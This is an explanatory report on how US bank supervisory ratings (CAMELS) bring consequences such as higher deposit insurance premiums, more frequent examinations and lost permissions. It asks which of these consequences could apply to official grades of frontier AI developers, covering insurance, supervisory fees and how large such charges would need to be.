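# Consequences of bank supervisory ratings and their possible counterparts for AI developers

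## What a bank rating is and how consequences attach to it

A supervisory rating is a grade that government examiners give a bank after examining its books, controls and management. In the United States the main rating system for banks is CAMELS, named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each bank also receives an overall grade, the composite rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which the agencies keep confidential. Under law and supervisory policy, a bank with a poor grade pays more for deposit insurance, is examined more often and may lose the freedom to buy other firms or enter new lines of business. So far as is publicly known, no official body grades the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in this way. Banks have received such grades for almost half a century, and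 their experience is evidence of how similar ratings might affect AI companies.

### Who examines banks, and what they grade

Several agencies share the work of examining banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, examines state-chartered banks that are its members and supervises the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines the remaining state-chartered banks. State regulators also examine the banks they charter, and a separate federal agency oversees credit unions.

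Because so many agencies examined banks, comparable ratings took time to develop. *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (Bergin and Stiroh, 2021), by a lawyer and a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve System, traces the practice back to at least 1926, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rated about 900 banks on a simple scale. Other supervisors devised their own scales. After a series of bank failures in the 1970s, Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), made up of the agencies, to make examinations uniform. In 1979 the council adopted a common scale with five components, and in 1996 it added a sixth, sensitivity to market risk. The 1996 version, the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System*, is still in force, although the council proposed a revision in May 2026.

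Examiners give each component its own grade from 1 to 5:

- **Capital:** whether the bank holds enough of it for the risks it runs.
- **Asset quality:** mainly the danger that borrowers will not repay.
- **Management:** how well the directors and executives identify, measure, monitor and control risk.
- **Earnings:** whether profits can support the bank's operations and its capital.
- **Liquidity:** whether the bank can find cash when it needs it, at a reasonable cost.
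- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how far a change in interest rates, exchange rates or other prices could hurt earnings or capital.

Examiners set the composite by weighing the six components according to the bank's situation, not by averaging them, and the 1996 text directs them to give management special consideration. They seem to do so. The agencies analysed grades from 2000 to 2025 for the council's 2026 Federal Register notice and found that management was the most influential component, particularly in recent years. Examiners also judge a bank relative to its size and complexity, so a small lender with a simple business can earn a 1 without elaborate control systems.

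This leaves much to judgement, as the council has openly said. Supervision exists partly because a bank can follow every rule and still be run dangerously, and someone has to decide when that is happening. The rating expresses that decision as a number that other officials can use.

### The five grades, and the line between 2 and 3

A bank with a composite rating of 1 is sound in every respect and has only minor weaknesses, which its board can handle routinely. A 2 means that the bank is fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that its board and managers are able and willing to correct. A bank with a 3 has weaknesses that may range from moderate to severe, and its management may lack the ability or the will to fix them in reasonable time. A 4 means that the bank has unsafe or unsound practices or conditions, and failure is a distinct possibility unless it deals with its problems. A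 bank with a 5 needs immediate outside help to survive, and its failure is "highly probable" under the FFIEC definition.

Most consequences begin at a rating of 3. Supervisors call a rating of 3 or worse "less than satisfactory", and many statutes and regulations use that phrase or require a rating of 1 or 2 for some privilege. By definition, failure "appears unlikely" for a bank rated 3. Consequences therefore start while the bank is still strong enough to repair itself, and they affect many banks that would have survived without them.

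The line between 2 and 3 also matters for component grades. A bank with a composite of 2 can lose privileges if its management grade is 3, even though examiners consider it sound overall. "Well managed" status, which a banking group needs for certain activities and purchases, depends on both the composite and the management grade. Fewer consequences start at 4 or 5.

### Who may see the grade, and why it is secret

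Examiners disclose the composite and component ratings to the bank's board and senior management. The agencies began to include component ratings in examination reports only in 1996 and 1997, after banks had asked for them. The report remains the property of the agency that issued it, and the bank may not share its ratings freely.

In the early 2000s, some insurers asked for a bank's CAMELS rating before they would sell liability cover for its directors and officers. The agencies responded in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), reminding banks that the law forbids disclosing the rating to unrelated third parties without permission, except in very limited circumstances, and that anyone who breaks the rule may face criminal penalties. The agencies' regulations allow a bank's parent company, directors, lawyers and auditors to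 see the information. Everyone else must rely on public material such as the bank's quarterly financial reports and any published enforcement orders.

Banks may soon be able to share confidential supervisory information in certain cases without asking first, under two proposals described in Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The recipients could include possible merger partners, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, though generally no more than three and only under a confidentiality agreement. Neither proposal would make the ratings public.

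Bergin and Stiroh give several reasons for keeping ratings secret. Examiners have access to everything in the bank, including its strategy and trading positions, which competitors would like to see. Examiners' judgements are also necessarily subjective. Finally, publication could worsen the problems behind a poor rating. News that a bank has trouble raising funds may lead its lenders to withdraw, and news of weak cybersecurity may attract attackers.

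*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues instead that supervisors should tell the market about downgrades, both to get the bank's attention and to show the public that supervisors are active. It adds that downgrades often come too late to be of much use. Congress set a precedent for disclosure by requiring the agencies to publish their separate ratings of how well banks serve the credit needs of their communities. But unlike a composite rating of 4, a poor community-lending rating gives depositors no reason to withdraw their money. The case for publishing is stronger for old ratings, or for industry totals like those the Federal Reserve already reports, than for a weak bank's current rating.

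Bergin and Stiroh observe that banks sometimes seem to choose not to expand when nothing in the public record would stop them. Because ratings are secret, an outsider cannot tell whether such a bank does not want to expand or is held back by its rating.

### What counts as a rating consequence

A rating consequence is a cost, restriction or lost privilege that law or supervisory policy ties to a rating. Such a consequence exists if officials would treat a bank differently when its rating changed but nothing else about it did.

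Much bank regulation fails this test. Under the system called prompt corrective action, restrictions begin when a bank's measured capital ratio falls below a threshold. The capital component of the rating differs from that ratio, since examiners can give a 3 to a bank whose capital exceeds the legal minimum if they think its risks call for more. A bank can be fined for breaking a law whatever its rating, and a bank that grows past an asset threshold takes on more obligations even if it is rated 1.

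Real rules often mix these triggers. Examiners normally visit a bank every 12 months. Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a law firm's account of a change that took effect in September 2026, lists the conditions for a state member bank to be examined every 18 months instead. The bank must have less than $6 billion in assets, be well capitalised, be free of formal enforcement proceedings and orders, meet certain conditions on changes of control, and have composite and management ratings of 1 or 2. The ratings are only one of these conditions, so a bank with excellent ratings but $7 billion in assets does not qualify.

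Most of the consequences of bank ratings were added after the rating scale was created. In 1979 the scale's main declared purpose was to identify banks that needed special attention, so that the agencies could direct their examiners to them. Congress and the regulators later found it convenient for other decisions. A 1991 statute used a composite rating of 5 as a trigger for limits on loans from the Federal Reserve. In 1996 Congress sped up some applications from well-managed groups, and in 1999 it required the same status for entry into a wider range of financial businesses. Bergin and Stiroh doubt that anyone has since reviewed these consequences as a whole, and ask whether the ratings can support all the uses lawmakers have given them.

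### Automatic and discretionary consequences

Some consequences follow from a bank's rating without any further decision. When examiners downgrade a small bank from 2 to 3, the FDIC applies a different minimum and maximum to the bank's deposit insurance rate. The loss of the 18-month examination interval and the loss of well managed status are also automatic.

Supervisors mostly have discretion over whether to take enforcement actions, which are agreements with a bank, or orders to it, to correct problems. A bank's rating counts as evidence for an action but does not require one. At a rating of 3, an action is possible. The definition of a 4 describes formal action as necessary in most cases, which leaves the supervisor a little discretion.

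Some rules fall between the two because they are discretionary on paper but close to automatic in practice. In a 2014 guidance letter, the Federal Reserve said it would consider applications to expand from organisations with a composite or component rating of 3 only in "very limited circumstances". The industry complained, with some reason, that this amounted to a binding rule.

The table lists the main consequences of each composite grade. It omits many exceptions, and the premium column applies only to small banks because the FDIC uses another method to set premiums for large ones.

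| Composite | Insurance premium | Examination interval | Permissions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Lowest range of rates | Up to 18 months for banks under $6 billion that meet the other conditions; otherwise 12 | Well managed status, if the management grade is also 1 or 2 | None, or an informal and limited response |
| 3 | Higher range | 12 months, with possible extra examinations in between | Loss of well managed status; approval to expand becomes rare | Possible, informal or formal |
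| 4 | Highest range | 12 months or less, with close attention | As for 3, plus limits on severance pay for executives and advance notice of new directors and senior executives | Formal action in most cases |
| 5 | Highest range | Ongoing attention | As for 4, plus statutory limits on loans from the Federal Reserve | At least as for 4; the bank needs outside help to survive |

Banks can predict automatic consequences, and two banks with the same grade get the same treatment. But one number cannot capture every difference between banks, and an automatic penalty lasts until examiners change the grade, even if the bank fixed the problem months earlier. Discretion lets supervisors consider such circumstances, but makes the consequences less predictable. Automatic rules still depend on judgement, which examiners exercise when they choose between a 2 and a 3.

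Two of the agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have recently narrowed their own discretion. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes a rule, effective 2 November 2026, that defines the "unsafe or unsound practice" on which many enforcement actions rest. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026), the rule counts harm to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which is every CAMELS component except management. Under the rule, a weak management grade by itself gives these two agencies less ground for an order, but the bank still automatically loses its well managed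 status.

### Three channels of influence

Bergin and Stiroh distinguish three channels through which ratings and their consequences are supposed to make a bank safer, and the FFIEC relied on this scheme in its 2026 notice. Bergin and Stiroh classify the mechanisms but do not measure how much each one affects banks.

**Communication.** The grade is a short, clear message to directors and executives about what worries the supervisor and how much. In a large bank, examiners may produce findings on everything from loan files to money-laundering filters, and a single number can reach a board that would never read them all. This channel works without any penalty, but the recipient has to understand the reasons for the grade, since a board cannot work out what to fix from a 3 alone.

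Under **direct restriction**, the supervisor limits the activity that creates the risk. A bank that treats its customers badly may get a poor grade for consumer compliance and lose permission to open new branches. The restriction protects people even if the bank never improves, because it stops the harm from spreading. To work well, it requires the supervisor to identify the bank's weakness exactly, and a framework with a separate response for each weakness would soon become complicated.

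The supervisor can also create an **incentive** by taking away something the bank values, even if it is unrelated to the fault, and giving it back once the bank has fixed the fault. A financial group that loses "well managed" status must sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve and needs its approval for certain new investments, including ones it might carry out well. Some of these could have made the group safer by diversifying its income.

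The argument for such a broad penalty is that neither supervisors nor managers know where controls will fail next, so it is better to push the whole firm to improve. Narrow penalties can also distort priorities. If weak capital planning stops a bank's dividends and weak controls against money laundering bring only a fine, managers may attend to capital first. But if a penalty is badly chosen, the bank may accept it and continue the harmful conduct. Bergin and Stiroh conclude that broad penalties require up-to-date ratings and should be lifted quickly once supervisors confirm that the problems are fixed.

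### The same question for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. It makes a model in a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips that fits the model to large amounts of data. The amount of calculation, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer may then release the model by giving outsiders access through a product or by publishing the model itself. It may also use the model inside the company, before release or without releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

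A developer grade, which is hypothetical, would be an official rating of the company. It would differ from a test of one model much as a CAMELS rating differs from a review of one loan. Suppose a developer received a poor grade for protecting its models from theft. Officials might restrict it directly, by forbidding it to train a more capable model until it improved its security, or create an incentive, by holding up an unrelated product. Banks with poor ratings face higher premiums, more frequent examinations, lost permissions and limits on growth. The question is which of these consequences could follow from a developer grade.

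## Higher insurance premiums for poorly rated firms

Every US bank with insured deposits pays a premium, which the FDIC calls an assessment, into the Deposit Insurance Fund. When a bank fails, the FDIC uses the fund to repay depositors up to a legal limit, then recovers what it can from the bank's assets. A poor rating raises the premium, and the published rules show roughly by how much.

### The base and the small-bank formula

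A bank's premium is its assessment base multiplied by its assessment rate. Under part 327 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the base is the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity (roughly the shareholders' money). A bank with $5.5 billion in assets and $500 million in tangible equity therefore pays on $5 billion, even if insurance covers only part of its funding. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks paid on their domestic deposits. The FDIC sets each bank's rate every quarter, using supervisory ratings and the bank's financial reports (FDIC, *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, 2022).

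The FDIC's method for setting a bank's insurance rate depends on the bank's size. It classes banks with less than $10 billion in assets as small, and once it has insured a small bank for five years, it sets the rate using a formula with eight inputs. Seven are financial ratios covering capital, pre-tax income, loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, foreclosed property, deposits bought through brokers, recent growth and the riskiness of the loan mix. The eighth is a weighted average of the six CAMELS component ratings. Capital and management each count for 25 percent of that average, asset quality for 20 percent, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk for 10 percent each.

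The FDIC multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results to a constant:

initial rate = constant + (multiplier 1 × input 1) + … + (multiplier 8 × input 8)

The multipliers come from a statistical model described in the regulation's *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The model uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, in this case that a bank will fail within three years. More capital lowers a bank's insurance rate, and more bad loans or worse component ratings raise it.

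The composite rating then sets a minimum and a maximum rate. Whatever the formula gives, a small bank pays between 5 and 18 basis points a year with a composite of 1 or 2, between 8 and 32 with a 3, and between 18 and 32 with a 4 or 5. These limits follow from an older text of the rule on LegalFix, a legal reference site, which gives lowest total rates of 3 basis points for a 3 and 11 for a 4 or 5. Those totals include the largest possible discount for unsecured debt, which is half the initial rate or 5 basis points, whichever is less. Without the discount they are 6 and 16, and a general increase of 2 basis points in January 2023 raised them to 8 and 18. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, confirms that the overall range for small banks was still 5 to 32 in mid-2026.

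Component ratings enter the formula for a bank's premium, and the composite rating sets limits on the premium. When examiners change a component rating during a quarter, the new rating applies from the date of the change, according to the text on LegalFix. A small bank that has no composite rating yet pays 2 basis points above the minimum until it receives one.

### What a downgrade costs a bank

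The table shows the yearly premium for a small bank with a $5 billion assessment base that pays the minimum rate for its composite. It leaves out the debt discount. The last column applies rates that the FDIC proposed in June 2026.

| Composite | Minimum rate (basis points) | Premium a year | Premium a year under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | 8 | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
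| 4 | 18 | $9.0 million | $8.0 million |

A downgrade from 2 to 3 costs this bank $1.5 million a year, and a downgrade from 3 to 4 costs another $5 million. If the bank earns 1 percent on its assets, a fairly normal return, its profit is about $55 million. The first downgrade takes less than 3 percent of that, and the two together take about 12 percent.

The same downgrade would raise some banks' premiums much less. The premium ranges for banks rated 2 and 3 overlap between 8 and 18 basis points, so a bank rated 2 with weak financial ratios may already pay 12. If its composite rating falls to 3, the new minimum does not affect it, and its premium rises only because its average component rating is worse. The extra charge is largest for a bank whose finances look strong but whose examiners are worried, for instance about management.

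The June 2026 proposal would cut small banks' rates by 2 basis points, back to the level before 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) attributes the cut to the fund having reached 1.43 percent of insured deposits, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent. The FDIC had apparently not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Because the cut is uniform, a downgrade would still add the same dollar amount to a bank's premium, as the table shows, but a fall from 2 to 3 would double the premium instead of raising it by 60 percent.

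The FDIC uses a scorecard for banks with $10 billion or more in assets. A bank's component ratings make up 30 percent of a performance score, and the rest measures how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets or a loss of funding. The FDIC then adjusts for how much the fund would lose if the bank failed, and it can change the total for risks that the scorecard misses. Initial rates run from 5 to 32 basis points, as they do for small banks, but the composite rating sets no minimum, so a downgrade raises the premium more gradually. The 2026 proposal would raise the threshold to $30 billion and switch 76 banks to the small-bank method, where the composite's limits would apply. Those banks could choose to stay on the scorecard for another eight quarters.

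### Why weak banks pay more

Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is safe. If a bank's risky loans pay off, its shareholders keep the profit, and if the loans fail badly enough, the FDIC absorbs much of the loss. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option, a right to sell an asset at a fixed price, and that it becomes more valuable as the bank takes more risk. Under a flat premium, a bank pays nothing for that extra value, so careful banks pay part of the cost of insuring reckless ones, and each bank can gain by taking more risk.

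The United States charged a flat premium for almost sixty years. In 1933 the rate was about 8.3 basis points (cents per $100 of deposits). After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s drained the fund, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge according to risk, and the first such rates applied from January 1993. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) lists every schedule since then. In the first, a well-capitalised bank paid 23 basis points if it was in the best supervisory group, 26 in the middle group (broadly, banks rated 3) and 29 in the worst. From 1996 to 2006 the three rates for banks covered by the main fund were 0, 3 and 17. The extra charge for a 3 was about 3 basis points in 1993 and 1996 and is about the same today, although the base is now wider. The charge for a 4 has varied much more.

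In theory, a fair premium equals the insurer's expected loss. If a bank has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year, and its failure would cost the fund 20 percent of the assessment base, the fair rate is 0.1 percent, or 10 basis points. The weakest banks pay less than their fair rate. For a bank rated 5, even a 50 percent chance of failure with the same loss would justify 1,000 basis points, or $500 million a year for the bank in the table. The actual rate is capped at 32 basis points, or $16 million, and stronger banks must pay the difference. A fair premium would make the bank fail, and the law requires the FDIC to consider how premiums affect banks' capital and earnings.

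When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The FDIC recovered the cost, about $16.7 billion, through a special assessment on other banks. The charge depended on the amount of uninsured deposits a bank held, not on its rating.

### Whether the price changes behaviour

Banks respond to what the FDIC charges for. The wider base, which took effect in April 2011, made borrowing in wholesale money markets more expensive for insured banks. In a 2013 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Lawrence Kreicher, Robert McCauley and Patrick McGuire found that the charge lowered short-term market rates and moved some of this business to branches of foreign banks, most of which paid no FDIC premium. But this was a response to a charge on a type of funding, so it gives little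 evidence that banks repaired their controls to save on premiums.

Evidence on how premiums affect bank risk comes mostly from comparisons between countries. Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven (2003) studied banks in 56 countries during the 1990s and concluded that deposit insurance encouraged banks to shift risk to the insurer, but less so where the scheme included features such as risk-based premiums and coverage limits. The comparison cannot fully rule out that better supervisors in those countries explain the difference.

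The effect of a higher premium after a US downgrade is harder to isolate, because the downgrade also brings demands from examiners and lost permissions. The 1996–2006 schedule probably gave banks the weakest incentive to limit risk, because most of the industry paid nothing and a bank could take on much more risk before its premium changed. The current formula charges for smaller differences in risk, although a bank already paying the minimum rate saves nothing by becoming safer.

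### Whether anyone could price an AI developer's risk

Insurance premiums that rise with a poor developer grade are hypothetical, and they would need an insurer that bears the loss. The FDIC has reason to set its prices carefully because it pays when it gets them wrong. No one has that role for frontier AI. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, the losses would fall on the grid's customers, their insurers and perhaps taxpayers. The developer would pay only if a court held it liable, and only up to what it owned. A government could take on the role by promising compensation, but it would then have to decide which harms to cover. The FDIC can count the insured deposits at a failed bank, but people might argue for years about whether a model caused an accident.

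The FDIC can use a bank's confidential rating to set premiums because it is a supervisor, but the bank may not show that rating to its private liability insurer. If AI developers' grades were as confidential as CAMELS ratings, only a public insurer could base premiums on them, unless the law allowed private insurers to see them.

An insurer also needs loss data, and the FDIC's is unusually good. The agency has recorded bank failures and the cost of each since 1934, and its model uses many years of reports from thousands of banks, some of which failed. Even in the quiet years from 2016 to 2021, about four banks failed each year, costing the insurance fund an average of $208 million a year. To judge how large the fund should be, the FDIC estimated how it would have performed from 1950 to 2010. A steady premium rate of 5.29 basis points would have kept the fund above zero through two banking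 crises, it found.

Insurers of AI developers can collect data on familiar claims, such as those over copyright, privacy and bad advice from a chatbot. They have no data on the catastrophes that most worry regulators, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Car accidents are mostly independent of one another, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies at once. Premiums for such risks would have to rest on expert opinion, which could include a developer's grade.

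Deposit insurance works because weak banks cannot leave it without losing most of their depositors. If insurance were voluntary for AI developers, those that expected high premiums could decline it, and the insurer would be left with the developers that needed it least. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause.

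### What insurers offer and exclude

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the US insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026.

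Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a specialist firm working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay when an AI system works worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, with an audit against its own standard. Such an audit resembles a rating tied to the price of insurance, though it examines a product rather than the whole company.

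Most of this cover suits firms that sell or use a particular product, and frontier developers have found it harder to buy enough. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims over a known list of books it had copied. That was five times the larger estimate of OpenAI's cover. An insurer that hesitates over such claims is unlikely to cover a catastrophe at any premium the developer would pay.

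### Proposals for compulsory cover

Because private insurers cannot pay for the largest disasters, several legal scholars want the law to require or provide insurance. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for compulsory liability insurance and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Developers would then pay in advance for some of the danger they create, but courts would have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a large one.

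Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes something closer to deposit insurance: a compulsory government scheme that would cover developers and charge each a fee based on its risk. Lacking loss data, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. The fees would help pay for safety research. A developer's grade could be one input to the fee, much as component ratings are in the FDIC's formula, though Trout's scheme does not depend on grades. The scheme's weak point is that developers would dispute the estimates, and there would be no record of past failures to settle the disputes.

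Nuclear power is an example of compulsory insurance for rare disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a US reactor operator must buy a set amount of private insurance, now $500 million for each large site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit for each reactor. Because operators pay most of the money after an accident, no one has to estimate its probability exactly beforehand. The FDIC's special assessment similarly charged banks after the 2023 bank failures. A pool of a few AI developers would be less reliable, since an accident that ruined one might also destroy the value of the others just as their payments fell due.

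### Fees that rise with a poor grade

A regulator could charge poorly rated firms more for supervision without insuring them. The OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it examines. Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent in 2027* (2026) reports that the agency will keep its surcharge for banks that need more supervision. The surcharge is 50 percent for a rating of 3 and 100 percent for a 4 or 5. The Farm Credit Administration, which supervises a network of lenders to farmers, also uses composite ratings to set fees. According to CustomsMobile, it treats a newly chartered lender as a 2 until its first examination.

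A surcharge on poorly rated firms is the easiest consequence to copy for AI developers because it requires no insurer or loss data, only the power to examine developers and a grade that reflects how much work each one causes. No AI regulator is known to charge one. It would be fair in a simple sense, since a developer with poor security takes up more of the examiners' time. It might also tempt an agency that kept the money to give worse grades. The agency could avoid this by fixing its total budget first and using the surcharge only to divide the cost among developers.

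Examiners' time is cheap, however. The OCC will charge $131 an hour for special examinations in 2027, and at that rate 5,000 extra hours would cost a developer $655,000.

### Whether the charge would be too small to matter

Critics can fairly object that such sums are trivial for a frontier developer. Suppose a regulator charged a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue the same extra rates on revenue that a small bank pays on its assessment base, 3 basis points for a rating of 3 and 13 for a rating of 4. The developer would pay an extra $15 million or $65 million, at most 0.13 percent of its revenue. A few basis points matter to a bank because its profit is only about 1 percent of its assets.

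The regulator could raise the rate or choose another base, such as spending on training compute. A charge of 1 percent on $10 billion of training compute would be $100 million. Whether that is enough to change a developer's behavior depends on the cost of earning a better grade. If a better grade required spending $30 million a year on security, even a purely selfish company would spend the money to avoid a $100 million charge, but not to avoid a $15 million one.

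A charge can also reward one specific action that officials can verify. The FDIC's 2026 proposal would take half a basis point off a large bank's rate if the bank showed that it could supply, within 48 hours, the documents a buyer would need. A bank with a $100 billion assessment base would save $5 million a year. An AI regulator might similarly lower the fee of a developer that showed, at short notice, that it could cut off all access to a stolen or malfunctioning model.

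A charge is a poor deterrent when a developer expects to gain billions by releasing a model before its rivals. It would have to exceed a gain that the regulator can only guess at, and if the guess were too low, the developer would pay and release the model anyway. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when harm rises steeply beyond some point, an error in setting a price does more harm than an error in setting a limit. His argument favours fees for failings whose damage grows gradually, such as slow repair of security flaws, and direct restrictions for models that could cause a catastrophe.

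## More frequent examinations

When a bank receives a poor rating, examiners come back sooner and look at more. This takes up the bank's staff time and disrupts its work, but it gives the supervisor more current information. Deposit insurance premiums and all other consequences of the rating depend on that information, because a rating describes a bank as examiners last found it.

### The legal cycle

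Section 1820(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code sets the 12-month interval between full on-site examinations and the 18-month exception for smaller, healthy banks. The size limit for the exception is now $6 billion in assets, up from $3 billion in the Code's 2021 edition.

The exception was once much narrower. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) reports that in 1992 it applied only to banks with a composite rating of 1 and less than $100 million in assets. By 1997 it covered banks rated 1 or 2 with up to $250 million, and Congress doubled that limit in 2006. The present limit is 60 times the original, while consumer prices have less than tripled since 1992. A looser schedule has support from both parties. *House Report 119-252* records a committee vote of 48 to 0 in July 2025 for a bill to give strong banks more flexibility.

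Raising the asset limit makes the rating matter to more banks. A bank with $5 billion in assets used to have an examination every 12 months whatever its rating. It can now go 18 months between examinations if it is rated 2, and it would lose that longer interval if examiners downgraded it to 3.

The OCC has also reduced what its examiners must do at each visit. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025) ended, from 1 January 2026, all examination activities for community banks that only the agency's own policy required. Moore & Van Allen's *OCC Bulletins and Proposed Rules Provide Relief for Community Banks*, a law firm's summary, gives as examples a fair-lending risk assessment in every cycle and a test of flood insurance files in every third. The statute still requires an examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners now base more of its content on the bank's risks, so a poor rating may affect the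 depth of an examination more than it did under a fixed list of activities.

### What a poor rating adds

Over six years, a $2 billion bank that stays rated 2 must have at least four examinations, and one that stays rated 3 must have at least six. A downgrade can bring a larger change for a state-chartered bank. Federal and state examiners may take turns examining a healthy bank, each accepting the other's work, but Rezende and Wu note that the rules forbid this for riskier banks. A well-rated state bank on the 18-month cycle may therefore see federal examiners only once in three years. After a downgrade, they could come every year, in addition to the state's own examiners.

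For a bank above the size limit, a downgrade does not change the legal minimum of one examination every 12 months. Supervisors may still examine any bank more often, demand progress reports or send a small team to check one problem. Such contact can become more frequent as ratings worsen. Under its 1985 policy, for example, the FDIC planned a visit or an off-site review, in addition to full examinations, at least once a year for banks rated 1 or 2, every six months for a 3 and every three months for a 4 or 5.

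The largest banks have examiners permanently on site. The OCC placed resident examiners in the 11 largest multinational banks it supervised in 1986. Because examiners are already there, a downgrade at such a bank changes the size of the team and what it studies, not how often it visits.

### When examinations became rarer

Agencies do not always have the staff to keep to their examination schedules. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter in its history of the banking crises of the 1980s, describes how the OCC and the FDIC came to rely more on computer analysis of banks' reports, and less on visits, from the mid-1970s. Between 1979 and 1984 the FDIC's field examination staff fell by 19 percent and the OCC's by 20 percent. Meanwhile, the number of banks rated 4 or 5 rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985.

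The table shows the average number of days between examinations of commercial banks.

| Composite rating | 1979 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 845 |
| 2 | 396 | 656 |
| 3 | 338 | 407 |
| 4 | 285 | 363 |
| 5 | 257 | 313 |

The agencies had meant to concentrate on troubled banks and examine them more often, but those banks also went longer between examinations. The agencies still examined them more often than healthy banks.

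Long intervals between examinations left supervisors with old ratings. Of the 1,617 banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, 565 had a rating of 1 or 2 two years before they failed. In 194 of those cases, the only known explanation for the good rating was that it was already more than a year old. When the FDIC counted only ratings less than a year old, the share of failing banks with a 1 or 2 fell from 36 percent to 26 percent. Fresher ratings would have helped, but about a quarter of the recently examined banks that failed had still looked sound to examiners.

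Fewer visits also made the off-site analysis worse. On-site examiners check whether a bank has reported its bad loans honestly, and with fewer of these checks, the computer models used less reliable figures.

The FDIC called the staff cuts "a public policy failure", but conceded that it could not prove that more examinations would have reduced losses. Oil and property prices were collapsing in Texas and neighbouring states, where many of the failures occurred, and some banks would have failed however often they were examined. The ratings became a better warning of failure after 1986, when the agencies hired more examiners and visited banks more often. But the crisis was well known by then, and examiners may have become more willing to give poor ratings.

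### Savings institutions without supervisors

The relocation of a regional supervisor provided the evidence that the FDIC lacked. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. In September 1983 the bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they were responsible for almost 500 institutions.

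Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because its causes were unrelated to the institutions' condition. They compared federally chartered institutions in the district with others that followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. Examinations in the district fell by 28 percent, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day. The district's institutions then put more of their assets into risky property lending than the comparison group did, by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average and by more than 7 points at the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

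These institutions' reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. When Kandrac and Schlusche excluded accounting items that did not represent real capital, they found that the ratio had fallen by about 1 point. A supervisor who relied on the reports would have wrongly concluded that these institutions had become safer.

The extra risk raised the odds of failure by about 30 percent, which the study estimates led to roughly 24 more failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the insurer. Other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign in early 1986, and the build-up of risky loans stopped. Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change, so the local economy is unlikely to explain the change.

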